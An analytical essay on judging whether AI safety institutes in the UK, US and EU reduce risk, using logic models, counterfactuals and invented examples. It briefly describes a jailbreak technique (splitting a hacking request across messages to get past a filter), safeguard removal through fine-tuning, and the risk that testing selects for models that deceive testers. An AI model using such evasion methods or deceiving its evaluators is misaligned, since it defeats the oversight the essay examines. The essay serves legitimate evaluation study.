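# How to tell whether new AI safety institutions are working

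## What AI safety institutions do and what it means for them to work

An AI safety institute is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI models, researches their risks and advises government, usually without power to block a release. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, the month of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three are technical bodies inside government, deal only with the safety of advanced AI, and have no regulatory powers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten countries besides the UK.

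Governments set up AI safety institutions to lower the risks of advanced AI. An institution can spend its budget and publish reports without lowering those risks. Judging whether it has lowered them requires some terms from programme evaluation, the field that studies whether public programmes achieve their aims.

### The institutions in late 2026

The UK institute began as a task force that ministers announced in April 2023 to study the most capable models. It became the AI Safety Institute that November and has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. The name changed just after a summit in Paris where US Vice President Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, according to Axios in *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025).

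By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute put its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. It also had priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing capacity. Araujo and colleagues, writing in 2024, had listed £100 million for the whole period to 2030, so the money has grown several times over. Much of the work is pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its developer releases it. Staff measure how far a model can assist a cyber attack, for example, or how well its safeguards hold up. (A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help, such as a filter on requests.)

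No law requires developers to hand over a model for any of this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, notes that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's. In October 2026 the Cabinet Office, in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), promised to look at stronger legal protections through a cyber security bill already before Parliament. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, then reported a new clause in that bill that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. When the committee published its findings on 18 November, it still listed the lack of statutory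 access to models among ten gaps in the UK's framework.

The US counterpart, which started as the US AI Safety Institute, has been renamed twice. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more attention to the commercial potential of AI, as Nextgov reported in *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. This second change came after the federal government adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill describes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

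The centre sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to evaluate capabilities that may threaten national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems and is charged with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

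Published figures for the US centre's budget differ. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. Transformer, in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, gives about $15 million for 2026 and reports that the UK institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Both ratios imply a UK budget of $80 million to $90 million, so the sources differ mainly on the US figure. Transformer's is higher because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The centre is small by either figure. It also has no permanent director, and in June 2026 the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models.

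Access in the US is voluntary too. In May 2026 the centre had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and had renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order in June allows the government 30 days to review a new system, according to PBS in *Trump signs executive order*. But companies need not submit anything, and the order expressly authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The same summary suggests that staying out could still damage a developer's reputation or invite national security scrutiny, which would make the arrangement less voluntary than it looks. A bill to write the centre into law passed the House science committee in June, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced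 by House Science* (2026). It would authorise $20 million, according to Transformer.

The large exception is the EU AI Office, which the European Commission launched in early 2024 with €46.5 million in setup funding. Araujo and colleagues describe its mandate as much broader and stronger than those of the first three institutes because it regulates the AI market across the EU. It has an AI safety unit and evaluates general-purpose models, as an institute does. But the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, also lets the Commission demand documents from a developer, evaluate a model without the developer's consent, and require the developer to restrict or recall it. From August 2026, the Commission can fine developers that refuse.

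The institutes also cooperate through an international network, which the US government first convened in San Francisco in November 2024. Its name no longer includes "safety" either, and NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Members use it to compare methods and have published a joint list of practices and open questions in measuring AI systems.

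An oversight council is a standing group of officials or experts that reviews risks or decisions and issues recommendations. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in the US currently has this role, since President Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from it. Councils seldom test anything themselves. Their members read what others have found, question people and agree on advice. A second laboratory can rerun an institute's test to see whether the flaw is really there, but there is no equivalent check for a recommendation. An evaluator has to ask whether the recipient accepted it, whether anyone carried it out, and whether things went better as a result.

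### The vocabulary, through one flaw

This example, including its numbers, is invented. A developer gives an institute access to a new model four weeks before release. Two testers discover that the model's filter, which should block requests for help breaking into computer networks, fails when a user spreads the request over several messages. They tell the developer, whose engineers repair the filter before release. Evaluators would break the case down as follows.

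| Term | Meaning | In the invented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | What the institution has to work with | Two salaries, computing time, early access to the model |
| Activity | What its staff do with the inputs | Three weeks of attempts to get past the filter |
| Output | What the institution produces | A report to the developer describing the flaw |
| Outcome | A change in what others do, or in the state of the world, that follows from the output | The developer repairs the filter |
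| Impact | The difference the institution made to the risk of harm from AI | A lower chance that someone uses the model to break into a network |

Outcomes differ from outputs in that someone outside the institution controls them. The institute can write a report, but the developer decides whether to repair the filter. If an institute has no legal powers, the developer also controls one of its inputs, early access to models, because a company can refuse access however large the institute's budget is. The UK institute had this problem in 2026, when it temporarily lost access to new American models.

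### The counterfactual

The table leaves out the hardest part. A repaired filter is a good thing, but the developer has testers of its own, and they might have found the flaw without any help. What would have happened without the institution is called the *counterfactual*, and the effect of the institution is the distance from it:

effect = result with the institution − result without it

Suppose the result is measured as the number of days on which the public can get past the filter. With the institute, that number is 0. If the developer's staff would otherwise have noticed the problem 20 days after release, the institute's effect is 0 − 20 = −20, or 20 days of exposure avoided. If the developer's own testers would have caught the flaw in the last week before release, the effect is 0 − 0 = 0. In both cases the institute's staff did the same work and the developer made the same repair, so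 no one could tell the two cases apart from the institute's files.

Usually an evaluator can only estimate how likely each version is. If there is a 60% chance that the developer would have caught the flaw before release, making the effect zero, and a 40% chance that the effect is −20 days, the expected effect is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−20) = −8 days.

*Additionality* is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the institution. Suppose the institute reports ten flaws in a year and developers repair nine of them, but would have repaired six of those anyway. The output is ten reports, the outcome is nine repairs, and three of those repairs are additional. An annual report that cited nine repairs would be accurate but would overstate the institute's contribution threefold.

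Estimating impact from days of exposure also requires estimating what intruders would do if the gap were closed. If each day of exposure carried a 0.1% chance of a serious intrusion, twenty days would carry a chance of about 2%. Closing the gap would remove that risk only if the intruder couldn't get the same help elsewhere. The Commons committee notes that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are difficult to control once released. Someone who can get equally good help from one of those models loses little when a company repairs the filter on another.

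No one can observe the second term in the formula, even with better records, because the developer releases this model only once, and the institute either tested it or did not. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Any value for the second term is an estimate based on other evidence, perhaps a similar model that no institute tested or the judgement of the engineers who made the repair.

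The most tempting substitute is the past, and for AI it is a poor one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a risk index stood at 1.0 when a government founded its institute and stands at 2.5 three years later. The institute looks like a failure. But models became far more capable over those years, and if the index would have reached 3.0 without the institute, its effect is 2.5 − 3.0 = −0.5, a real reduction inside a rising total. So when the Commons committee warns that frontier AI is "advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks", that is a reason to worry about the risk, but it is no evidence either way about the institute. (A falling index would prove just as little.)

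An institution's effect also depends on what it is compared with. The UK institute could be compared with leaving its testing to the companies, or with spending its £66 million on a regulator. A minister deciding whether to legislate needs a third comparison, between the institute with voluntary access and the same institute with a legal right to access. An evaluation that does not name its alternative has not estimated any of these effects.

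### Busy, influential, or lowering risk

An AI safety institute might be said to "work" if it is active, if people act differently because of it, or if it lowers the risk of harm. An institute can meet one of these standards without meeting the others, and the US centre in 2026 may be an example. Two unnamed sources told Transformer that the centre was continuing its testing and research as before, and it seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the Commerce Department used export controls to block them. Yet Transformer found that the centre was only peripherally involved in that decision, which White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders fought over, and that its evaluations had little influence on the outcome. This is one outlet's reconstruction of a closed process, and officials may have relied on the tests more than its reporters could see.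 If the account is right, though, counting the models the centre tested would not have shown how little its work affected the decision.

Praise for the UK institute also tends to confuse output, influence and effect on risk. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call it highly effective, citing the dozens of vulnerabilities it has identified, the safety non-profits that use its testing tools, the technical talent it has brought into government and the other countries that have set up similar institutes. Identifying vulnerabilities is output. The use of its tools and the similar institutes abroad are fairly good evidence of influence, since other organisations chose to put effort into them. None of this is direct evidence that the institute reduced risk. The foreign institutes show that governments believed in the model, which they could have done whether or not it lowered risk in Britain.

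An institute's influence can even make the public less safe. A developer that relies on the institute to find flaws may cut back its own testing, and the institute's staff may then miss a flaw the developer would otherwise have caught. Araujo and colleagues record a related criticism, that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality.

What counts as success may also depend on what a government wants its institute to achieve. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the US centre. They include the adoption of AI throughout the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, the tracking of competition with China, secure deployment and protection from adversaries. The centre could do well on the first three while the risk of harm stayed the same or rose.

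An institute can also lower risk while producing few visible results. A developer that expects outside testers may strengthen its safeguards before they arrive, leaving them few flaws to find and report. A short list of findings is therefore equally consistent with an institute whose presence has made companies careful and one whose testers are not very good.

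## How testing and advice could lower risk: logic models

An evaluator needs an account of how an institute's work should lower risk, detailed enough to check step by step, to distinguish an institute that makes companies careful from one with weak testers. Evaluators call this a *logic model*, a diagram or list of the steps by which resources should lead to impact, with the assumptions behind each step.

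### Building a model that can fail

The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004), written for projects the American charity funds, arranges a programme in five boxes, from inputs to impact. Working from left to right, the reader turns each arrow between the boxes into an "if ... then" sentence. For example, if an institute has early access to a model, then its staff can test it, and if they test it, then they will find flaws to report. Writing out these sentences shows whether a plan assumes that a published report will make the public safer without giving the steps in between.

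The guide, which the foundation wrote with community projects in mind, also suggests expecting short-term outcomes in one to three years and impact in seven to ten. For the institutes founded in November 2023, that would mean waiting until at least late 2030 to look for impact. An AI institute's logic model should instead tie its dates to the release of new AI models, because a developer can repair a filter in a week and undo the repair with its next update.

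The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its central guidance on evaluation, uses "theory of change" for a detailed account that gives the mechanism behind each step, the assumption the step rests on and the evidence for that assumption. The Government of Canada's *Theory-Based Approaches to Evaluation* makes a similar distinction, using "logic model" for the sequence of events alone. The UK government also recommends a "negative programme theory", which lists all the reasons the steps might not happen, and advises evaluators to consult the people involved. For a testing institute, those people include the developers' engineers, who know why repairs get delayed.

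A logic model is testable if some observation would count against it. The claim "When the institute reports a serious flaw, the developer repairs it before release in at least seven cases out of ten" could turn out false within a year, whereas "Testing makes AI safer" is compatible with almost any record. Each arrow in the model needs an assumption, an observation that would show the assumption false, and a date for checking. Staff at the AI Security Institute already work this way on single tests. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute changed its name in February 2025, describes how they write down the method, the scoring and the kind of headline claims they expect before they receive the AI model.

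Official accounts of the institute's own purpose are less specific. The AI Security Institute names three routes to impact: keeping governments informed, turning research into international protocols, and serving as an independent technical partner to developers. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that test findings strengthen safeguards and help companies decide what to release. The factsheet doesn't state the assumptions behind these steps or any result that would cast doubt on them, so an evaluator has to supply both.

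### Pre-deployment testing, arrow by arrow

| Step | Assumption | What would show it false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The institute gets access | Developers hand over the model they will release, with enough time and permissions for a real test | Major models come out untested, or differ from the version the institute saw |
| Its staff find a flaw | Their methods bring out what a determined attacker could bring out | Outsiders soon find serious flaws in models the institute had examined |
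| They tell the developer | Staff are free to share the finding, and it reaches someone who can act on it in time | Secrecy rules hold reports back, or reports arrive after release |
| The developer fixes it | A repair exists, and the developer prefers it to leaving the flaw open | Models come out with reported flaws still open |
| The fix lasts | Later updates leave the repair intact | The same attack works again after an update |
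| Misuse becomes harder | Attackers cannot get equally good help elsewhere | Attackers switch to another model at little cost |

The whole chain also depends on the assumption that nobody else would have found the flaw. If developers' own testers kept finding the same flaws without having seen the institute's reports, that would be evidence against this assumption.

How thoroughly an institute can test a model depends on how much access and time the developer gives it. In *Early lessons*, the AI Security Institute asks for a version of the model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and permission to train the model further. Its quickest automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Its deepest tests take several weeks, so a developer that allows one week has given enough access only for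 a light test.

In May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reported that three of the four major developers had failed to give the UK institute early access to their latest models. It also warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which testers examine one version and the public receives another. Cooperation has grown since then, and in May 2026 the AI Security Institute announced a new collaboration that covers safeguard testing. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most outside evaluators still get only the access that ordinary users have, and that a few projects with government institutes have had deeper access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still describes a gap between the secure testing arrangements that are possible and those in use.

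The second step, finding the flaw, depends on the premise that if a model does not show a capability in tests, it probably cannot do harm with it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies this premise in many safety arguments, and there are good reasons to doubt it. The UK institute's staff wrote that they had "a long way to go" before they could claim to draw out everything a motivated attacker could. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a RAND working paper, gives the example of Meta, which tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests but did not account for users removing the safeguards through further training, which is cheap. An evaluator could directly measure how well the institute finds flaws by having a developer plant ten known weaknesses in a test copy of a model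 and counting how many the staff find.

In *Early lessons*, the staff were still working out how to tell developers about findings that touched on national security. Once told, the developer chooses whether to make a repair. Evaluators may not be able to suggest one. *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and dangerous capabilities, concedes that evaluators may be able to show that a model is unsafe without being able to say how to make it safe. Repairs also differ in how much work they take. Blocking one phrasing of a request takes an engineer an afternoon, whereas retraining a model could delay a release by weeks. If developers make all the easy repairs and few of the hard ones, an average repair rate will overstate the protection gained, so an evaluator should count the two kinds separately.

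Whether a fix lasts is probably the easiest step to check, because testers can rerun the attack that worked before, but few do so routinely. Brundage and colleagues describe current assessments as one-off snapshots and note that companies frequently update their systems without letting outsiders assess them again. They warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

### A worked example with 100 flaws

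All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that the models due for release in one year contain 100 serious flaws. The chance that the institute has access to the model with a given flaw is 0.8. If it has access, the chance that its staff find the flaw is 0.5. The chance that the developer then hears of it and fixes it is 0.7, and the chance that the fix lasts is 0.5. Finally, the chance that nobody else would have found the flaw is 0.4. The number of flaws removed because of the institute is

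100 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 5.6

| Step | Chance | Flaws left after this step | Final result if this chance rises by 0.1 | Final result if this chance becomes 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Access | 0.8 | 80 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Found | 0.5 | 40 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Fixed | 0.7 | 28 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Fix lasts | 0.5 | 14 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Nobody else would have found it | 0.4 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 14.0 |

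The institute could truthfully announce 28 repairs, five times its real effect. The real effect is small because, although each of the five steps has a moderate chance of success, those chances multiply to only 0.056.

Since the chances multiply, the lowest one has the most room for improvement. Here the lowest is the chance that nobody else would have found the flaw, which the institute can raise by choosing different targets. The UK institute's staff say they look for areas where government has special expertise, such as national security, and where they would not duplicate other people's work. For more ordinary flaws, the chance that only the institute would find them may be low, since Brundage and colleagues judge that outside assessors put in only a fraction of the effort of the best internal teams. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives a more optimistic view of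 outsiders, because thousands of people are willing to test models and their backgrounds differ from the developers'. This supports opening models to many testers more than it supports having one institute with a hundred technical staff.

The best step to improve also depends on cost. Suppose the same money could pay either for more testers, raising the chance of finding a flaw from 0.5 to 0.6, or for a retest after every update, raising the chance that a fix lasts from 0.5 to 0.7. The extra testers would bring the total to 6.7, and the retests would bring it to 7.8.

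The steps also affect one another. If managers reward staff for the number of flaws they find, staff will look for easy ones. The chance of finding a flaw might rise to 0.7 while the chance that nobody else would have found it drops to 0.2. The institute would then find 56 flaws instead of 40, but its effect would fall from 5.6 to 3.9.

The figure of 5.6 would be imprecise even if the inputs were real estimates. If each chance could be 0.1 higher or lower, the result could range from 2 to 13. The figure also counts all flaws equally, though some are more dangerous than others, and it doesn't measure whether removing them makes misuse harder. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere in half the cases, removing the flaws would make a difference for only 2.8 of them. On the other hand, the figure leaves out flaws that never arise because a developer expected a test. Apollo Research lists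 this as a separate way for auditing to work, and counting findings can't measure it.

The same arithmetic helps assess the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument that testing is meaningless unless someone has the power to block a release. If the law made access and repair certain in the invented case, the total would rise from 5.6 to 10. That is a large gain, but the testing institute would still miss half of the flaws and half of the repairs would still not last, because legal power alone improves neither step. Testing without such powers would be meaningless only if it led developers to repair almost nothing that they would not have repaired anyway. This is plausible for expensive repairs and much less so for cheap ones.

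### Advice, standards, tools and recommendations

Advice to government lowers risk only by changing decisions. The institute tests a model, officials interpret the result and decide differently because of it, and the new decision makes harm less likely. The weakest step is often the interpretation. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, calls this the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. When a model misbehaves under test conditions, worried readers see a dangerous ability, while sceptics reply that the testers prompted it to misbehave. Agreeing in advance which result should trigger which action would help, and the UK institute's staff were working on such thresholds when they wrote *Early lessons*. To check whether advice changed a decision, an evaluator can ask officials what they would have done if the test had come out the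 other way. If they would have done the same thing, the advice had no effect on the decision.

Advice about future models also depends on the assumption that evaluators will see weaker precursor abilities before dangerous ones appear. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* identifies this as the second premise of many safety arguments. A dangerous ability that appeared without such a warning would disprove the assumption.

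Technical standards could lower risk if the institute's methods go into a common standard, other testers adopt it and get more reliable results, and developers or regulators act on those results. Current results could be more reliable. Paskov and colleagues show that rewording a question can substantially change a model's score, and that one widely used science test gave noticeably different results over ten runs. In the EU, better measurement could have legal consequences because the AI Office can act on test results. But the working paper also warns that a rigid standard can do harm. Test questions leak into training data and new abilities appear, so developers may keep passing a test that no longer measures the danger. This approach has failed if models that meet the standard are no safer than models that do not.

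Shared tools could lower risk by a more modest route. The UK institute publishes Inspect, free software for running tests on AI models, and in November 2024 Apollo Research announced that it was adopting Inspect and would contribute features to it. Adoption is easy to observe, but it lowers risk only if the adopters run more or better tests than they would have run otherwise. Apollo's work already included testing models, and it had at least one alternative to Inspect, the evaluation organisation METR's Vivaria platform. In such a case, the shared tool probably saves engineering time, which Apollo could spend on testing. Sharing a tool could also raise risk, because a fault in it could make everyone who uses it miss the same flaw.

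In the logic model for an oversight council, members choose a question, gather evidence and make a recommendation, the recipient accepts it and carries it out, and the risk falls as a result. Acceptance is the easiest step for councils to count and also the easiest to inflate, because a council can get nearly everything accepted by recommending what the department already plans to do. An evaluator should therefore record the department's plans before the council reports. A minister may also accept a recommendation in public without giving anyone a budget or a deadline for carrying it out. Even a recommendation that officials carry out in full can be bad advice, so the evaluator also needs evidence about the risk itself, which the council's own files will not contain.

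### How an institution could raise risk

The worst result in the chains above is that nothing changes, but an institution can also do damage. Apollo Research listed several ways this could happen in its 2023 theory of change. A clean test result may give ministers, customers or the developer more confidence than the test justifies, either because testers misjudge their own methods or because a developer deliberately uses the audit to create false confidence. Developers may also cut back their own safety work, and may point to the auditors to escape liability after an accident. If developers keep only the models that pass, they may select for models that are good at deceiving testers.

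A small cutback in developers' own testing would be enough to cancel the benefit in the invented example, where the institute removes 5.6 flaws out of 100. Suppose the developers rely on the institute, test less, and miss six flaws that they would otherwise have found and permanently repaired. The public is then slightly worse off, even though the institute still announces 28 repairs. An evaluation of the institute's findings alone could not detect this. Evaluators would also need to know how much testing the developers do themselves, and whether that amount falls after the institute starts work.

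Apollo replies that testing need not catch everything to be worthwhile, and that careful communication, better methods and licensing of auditors would keep false confidence small. In a similar defence, staff at the UK institute wrote that the science was too new for testing to act as certification, and the institute does not declare any system safe. This answers the charge that the institute itself claims too much, but readers may still place too much confidence in a model when its developer announces that a government institute has tested it.

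Brundage and colleagues have since proposed a more systematic remedy, a scale of four AI Assurance Levels that would show readers how much an audit takes on trust. At the first level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the fourth, they could rule out serious deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. These labels should help expert readers, but experience with financial auditing suggests they may help other readers less. The paper notes that financial auditors still struggle with an "expectations gap" between what they undertake to do and the public's belief that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud.

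A more hostile argument is that testing replaces binding rules. The undated post *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, starts from Apollo's own list of assumptions. The first two are that regulations demand external audits and that they demand action when an audit finds something alarming. The post argues that no such regulations exist, so the later steps in the chain achieve nothing, and that work on testing draws money and talent away from the campaign to pass them. It also argues that testing reverses the burden of proof, because outsiders now have to show that a particular system is dangerous when companies should have to show that their systems will not cause a catastrophe. According to the post, evaluators are poorly placed to show this because they depend on the companies for access, and insiders have told its author that they cannot criticise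 the companies in public for fear of losing it.

Several commenters under the post disagreed. One pointed out that regulations such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 do exist, and said that evaluators had often helped get them passed. Others argued that lawmakers find it easier to require tests once competent testers and workable methods exist. A commenter compared the burden of proof for AI with that for medicines in the US, where the government did not make manufacturers prove both safety and efficacy until 1962, after earlier laws had laid the groundwork.

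The commenters are right about the first assumption, at least in Europe, because of the Commission's powers under the AI Act. The second assumption remains weak elsewhere. The post's author knew of no model that a company had been forced to delay or restrict because of an outside evaluation. The US Commerce Department's move to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026 is not a clear exception if Transformer is right that the US centre's tests had little influence on it. The complaint about dependence has the best support, since even Brundage and colleagues, who favour more auditing, find that evaluators rely on companies' goodwill.

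Leicht describes a slower form of the same harm. Each time a developer releases a model despite an alarming test result and nothing bad follows, the next alarming result becomes easier to ignore. Leicht does not oppose testing, but suggests that evaluators end their reports by recommending whether to release the model, so that everyone can see later whether they raised a false alarm. An explicit recommendation would also make the advice chain easier to evaluate, because it can turn out to be wrong.

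Leicht and the ControlAI adviser both argue from incentives, and neither measures how far testing displaces or weakens binding rules. If testing strongly displaced such rules, ministers with a respected testing institute would cite the institute as a reason not to legislate. Britain has had such an institute since 2023, and in October 2026 its government promised to look at stronger legal protections. That counts against the idea that voluntary testing permanently replaces law, but Britain might have acted sooner without the institute.

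## What institutes count about themselves

An evaluator filling in a logic model with real numbers will probably start with the figures institutes publish about themselves. Some are useful, but nearly all describe inputs and outputs.

### The UK annual report

The AI Security Institute was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in the year to March 2026. The department's annual report to Parliament for that year calls the institute "the leading government capability in the world" for research on AI safety and security (DSIT, 2026). To support this claim, the department's top official cites tests of more than 30 leading models, a first Frontier AI Trends Report, access agreements with the main developers and a technical staff of more than 100. The department's research budget for the next four years includes £240 million for the institute.

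Staff, money and access agreements are inputs, while the tests and the trends report are outputs. The closest thing to an outcome in this account is other organisations' use of Inspect, the institute's free testing software, but the official gives no figure for that use.

Even the number of models tested is hard to interpret. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the institute's director (Beaumont, 2025), had already given the same figure the previous December. It appears to be a running total since testing began, so readers cannot work out how many models the institute tested during the year in question. They also cannot tell whether 30 is nearly all of the advanced models released or only half.

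DSIT places the institute's work under an outcome called "technology you can trust", together with online safety and the cyber security of public services. Its only indicator is the share of UK adults who report encountering potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the past four weeks, which Ofcom, the communications regulator, measures by survey. The share was 63% in spring 2022, 68% in both 2023 and 2024, and 66% in the summer of 2025.

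This indicator does not measure the institute's work. The survey covers about 50 kinds of harm that people meet while using online services, whereas the institute's staff test such things as whether a model could help someone break into a network or misuse biology. Adults answering the survey cannot know whether a developer has repaired a safeguard against either of these. The latest survey was also too early to reflect the trends report that DSIT names as a key achievement of the year, because it took place in June and July 2025, about five months before the institute published the report. The department's list of ten principal risks doesn't help an evaluator either, because none of the ten is harm from advanced AI.

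In DSIT's defence, the department said its indicators reflected areas it wanted to influence, and it was already updating them. A better indicator would also be hard to choose without first defining the harms and the acceptable risks, because the department would have no level of risk to aim for. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the need for this definition first among ten gaps in the UK's framework.

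In the same report, DSIT measures the results of some of its other work but gives no comparable figure for the institute. It had a target of 85% of premises with access to gigabit broadband by the end of 2025, and coverage had reached 86% by July. It also credits Consult, an AI tool that analyses responses to public consultations, with saving 2,418 staff hours on three consultations. The Consult figure includes a counterfactual, since officials would otherwise have spent those hours reading.

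Beaumont's own review of 2025 lists ten achievements, and most of them are tests, publications, grants, exercises and partnerships. The closest to an outcome is that the institute "uncovered and helped fix critical vulnerabilities". Beaumont gives numbers for the vulnerabilities that testers uncovered but none for those that developers fixed. Testers found "dozens" in work with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against biological misuse, and 62,000 in an exercise with the security company Gray Swan.

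These two numbers are almost certainly not in the same unit. If the larger one counts every successful attack, a thousand people using the same trick would add a thousand vulnerabilities to the total, even though one repair might remove them all. Beaumont does not define "vulnerability" for either number.

### The American record

The US centre publishes fewer figures about itself. In May 2026, NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that the centre, then still abbreviated CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST also wrote that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", but it did not count them or the flaws that might have prompted them.

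The US count of 40 evaluations can't be compared directly with the UK count of 30 models, because staff may evaluate one model several times, perhaps once for its cyber abilities and once for chemistry, or once before release and once after. So although the US institute has roughly an eighth of the budget, the counts don't show that it gets more testing for its money, or which institute does more work, let alone better work.

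What the centre makes public has also changed since the administration restricted its publications in June. The order concerned reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to a newspaper story relayed by Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. By November the Associated Press story on ABC News described it as having stopped publishing its research altogether, which is too broad. Since June the centre has published assessments of Chinese models, among them GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and testing. In late November it released a draft guide for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is the administration's "super intelligence", and uplift is the improvement in what people can do when AI helps them.)

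Every evaluation of a particular model that NIST lists among the centre's updates since June 2025 is of a Chinese model, which the testing agreements do not cover. Outsiders can read detailed results for those models, but for the unreleased American models that the agreements cover, they have only a count, "more than 40".

A single published assessment is more useful to an evaluator than that total. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated 32-step attack against a company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

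The institutes published these results on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released the model and four days before the date by which it planned to make the weights public. That left very little time to strengthen the safeguards before people could download copies that Moonshot couldn't recall. A count of evaluations gives this one the same weight as a test finished a month before release.

Tallies also mix tests with different purposes. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (CAISI, 2026) found that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the frontier. An earlier CAISI evaluation found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but still behind the leading American ones. Such findings help the centre with its task of tracking competition with China, and may help officials judge how soon dangerous abilities will be available to everyone.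 But a model's lag behind the frontier gives nobody a reason to repair a safeguard, so an evaluator should not count these tests as steps towards a repair.

### The judgement "highly effective"

Cavanaugh and Camilleri relied largely on facts of this kind when they called the UK institute "highly effective" in November 2026. It would be unfair to expect a full evaluation from their article, a short opinion piece about what the institute should do next. But ministers and journalists often reason the same way, so the steps missing between these facts and that conclusion are worth setting out.

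The article begins with the dozens of vulnerabilities, which it credits to DSIT's annual report. To judge whether this lowered risk, a reader would need to know how many of them were serious, how many the developers fixed and how many the developers' own testers would have missed. The article gives none of these numbers, and it does not compare the institute with any other use of the same money.

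The next piece of evidence is the technical talent that the institute has drawn into government, which is an input. Skilled staff make good testing more likely, and hiring them for less than companies pay is an achievement. But an institute could employ excellent researchers who have too little access to find much.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri also write that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, partly in recognition of the UK institute's success. The dates make this doubtful. Japan, one of the two countries they name, set up its institute only three months after Britain. Their source for the ten is a government announcement of the agreement to launch the international network, which first met in November 2024. Governments that had joined by then were copying an institute that was less than a year old and had almost no record. They may have admired the idea or wanted to take part in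 the same discussions.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* that Apollo Research gave up its own testing framework after a three-month trial of AISI's tool, Inspect, because Inspect had features "which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, which had a rival platform, now runs its evaluations on a system built around Inspect. Apollo's remark is more useful evidence than the number of people who have contributed code to Inspect (more than 240), because Apollo was in a position to know what it would have had to build without it. However, AISI chose which users to quote, and disappointed users rarely appear in announcements. Saving a tester several months also doesn't show that Inspect reduces harm.

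The article's account of the institute's access to models counts against its own verdict. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their reviews, and 17 days passed before the institute regained access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri treat this as a threat to the institute's future, but it is also evidence about how well the institute works now, because for those 17 days it could not do its main job on the models that mattered most. The institute may well be highly effective, but the article's evidence supports only the narrower claim that it is productive and that other testers value its software.

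### Why the number of flaws can rise

The number of flaws that an institute finds depends on two things:

flaws found = flaws present × share of them that testers find

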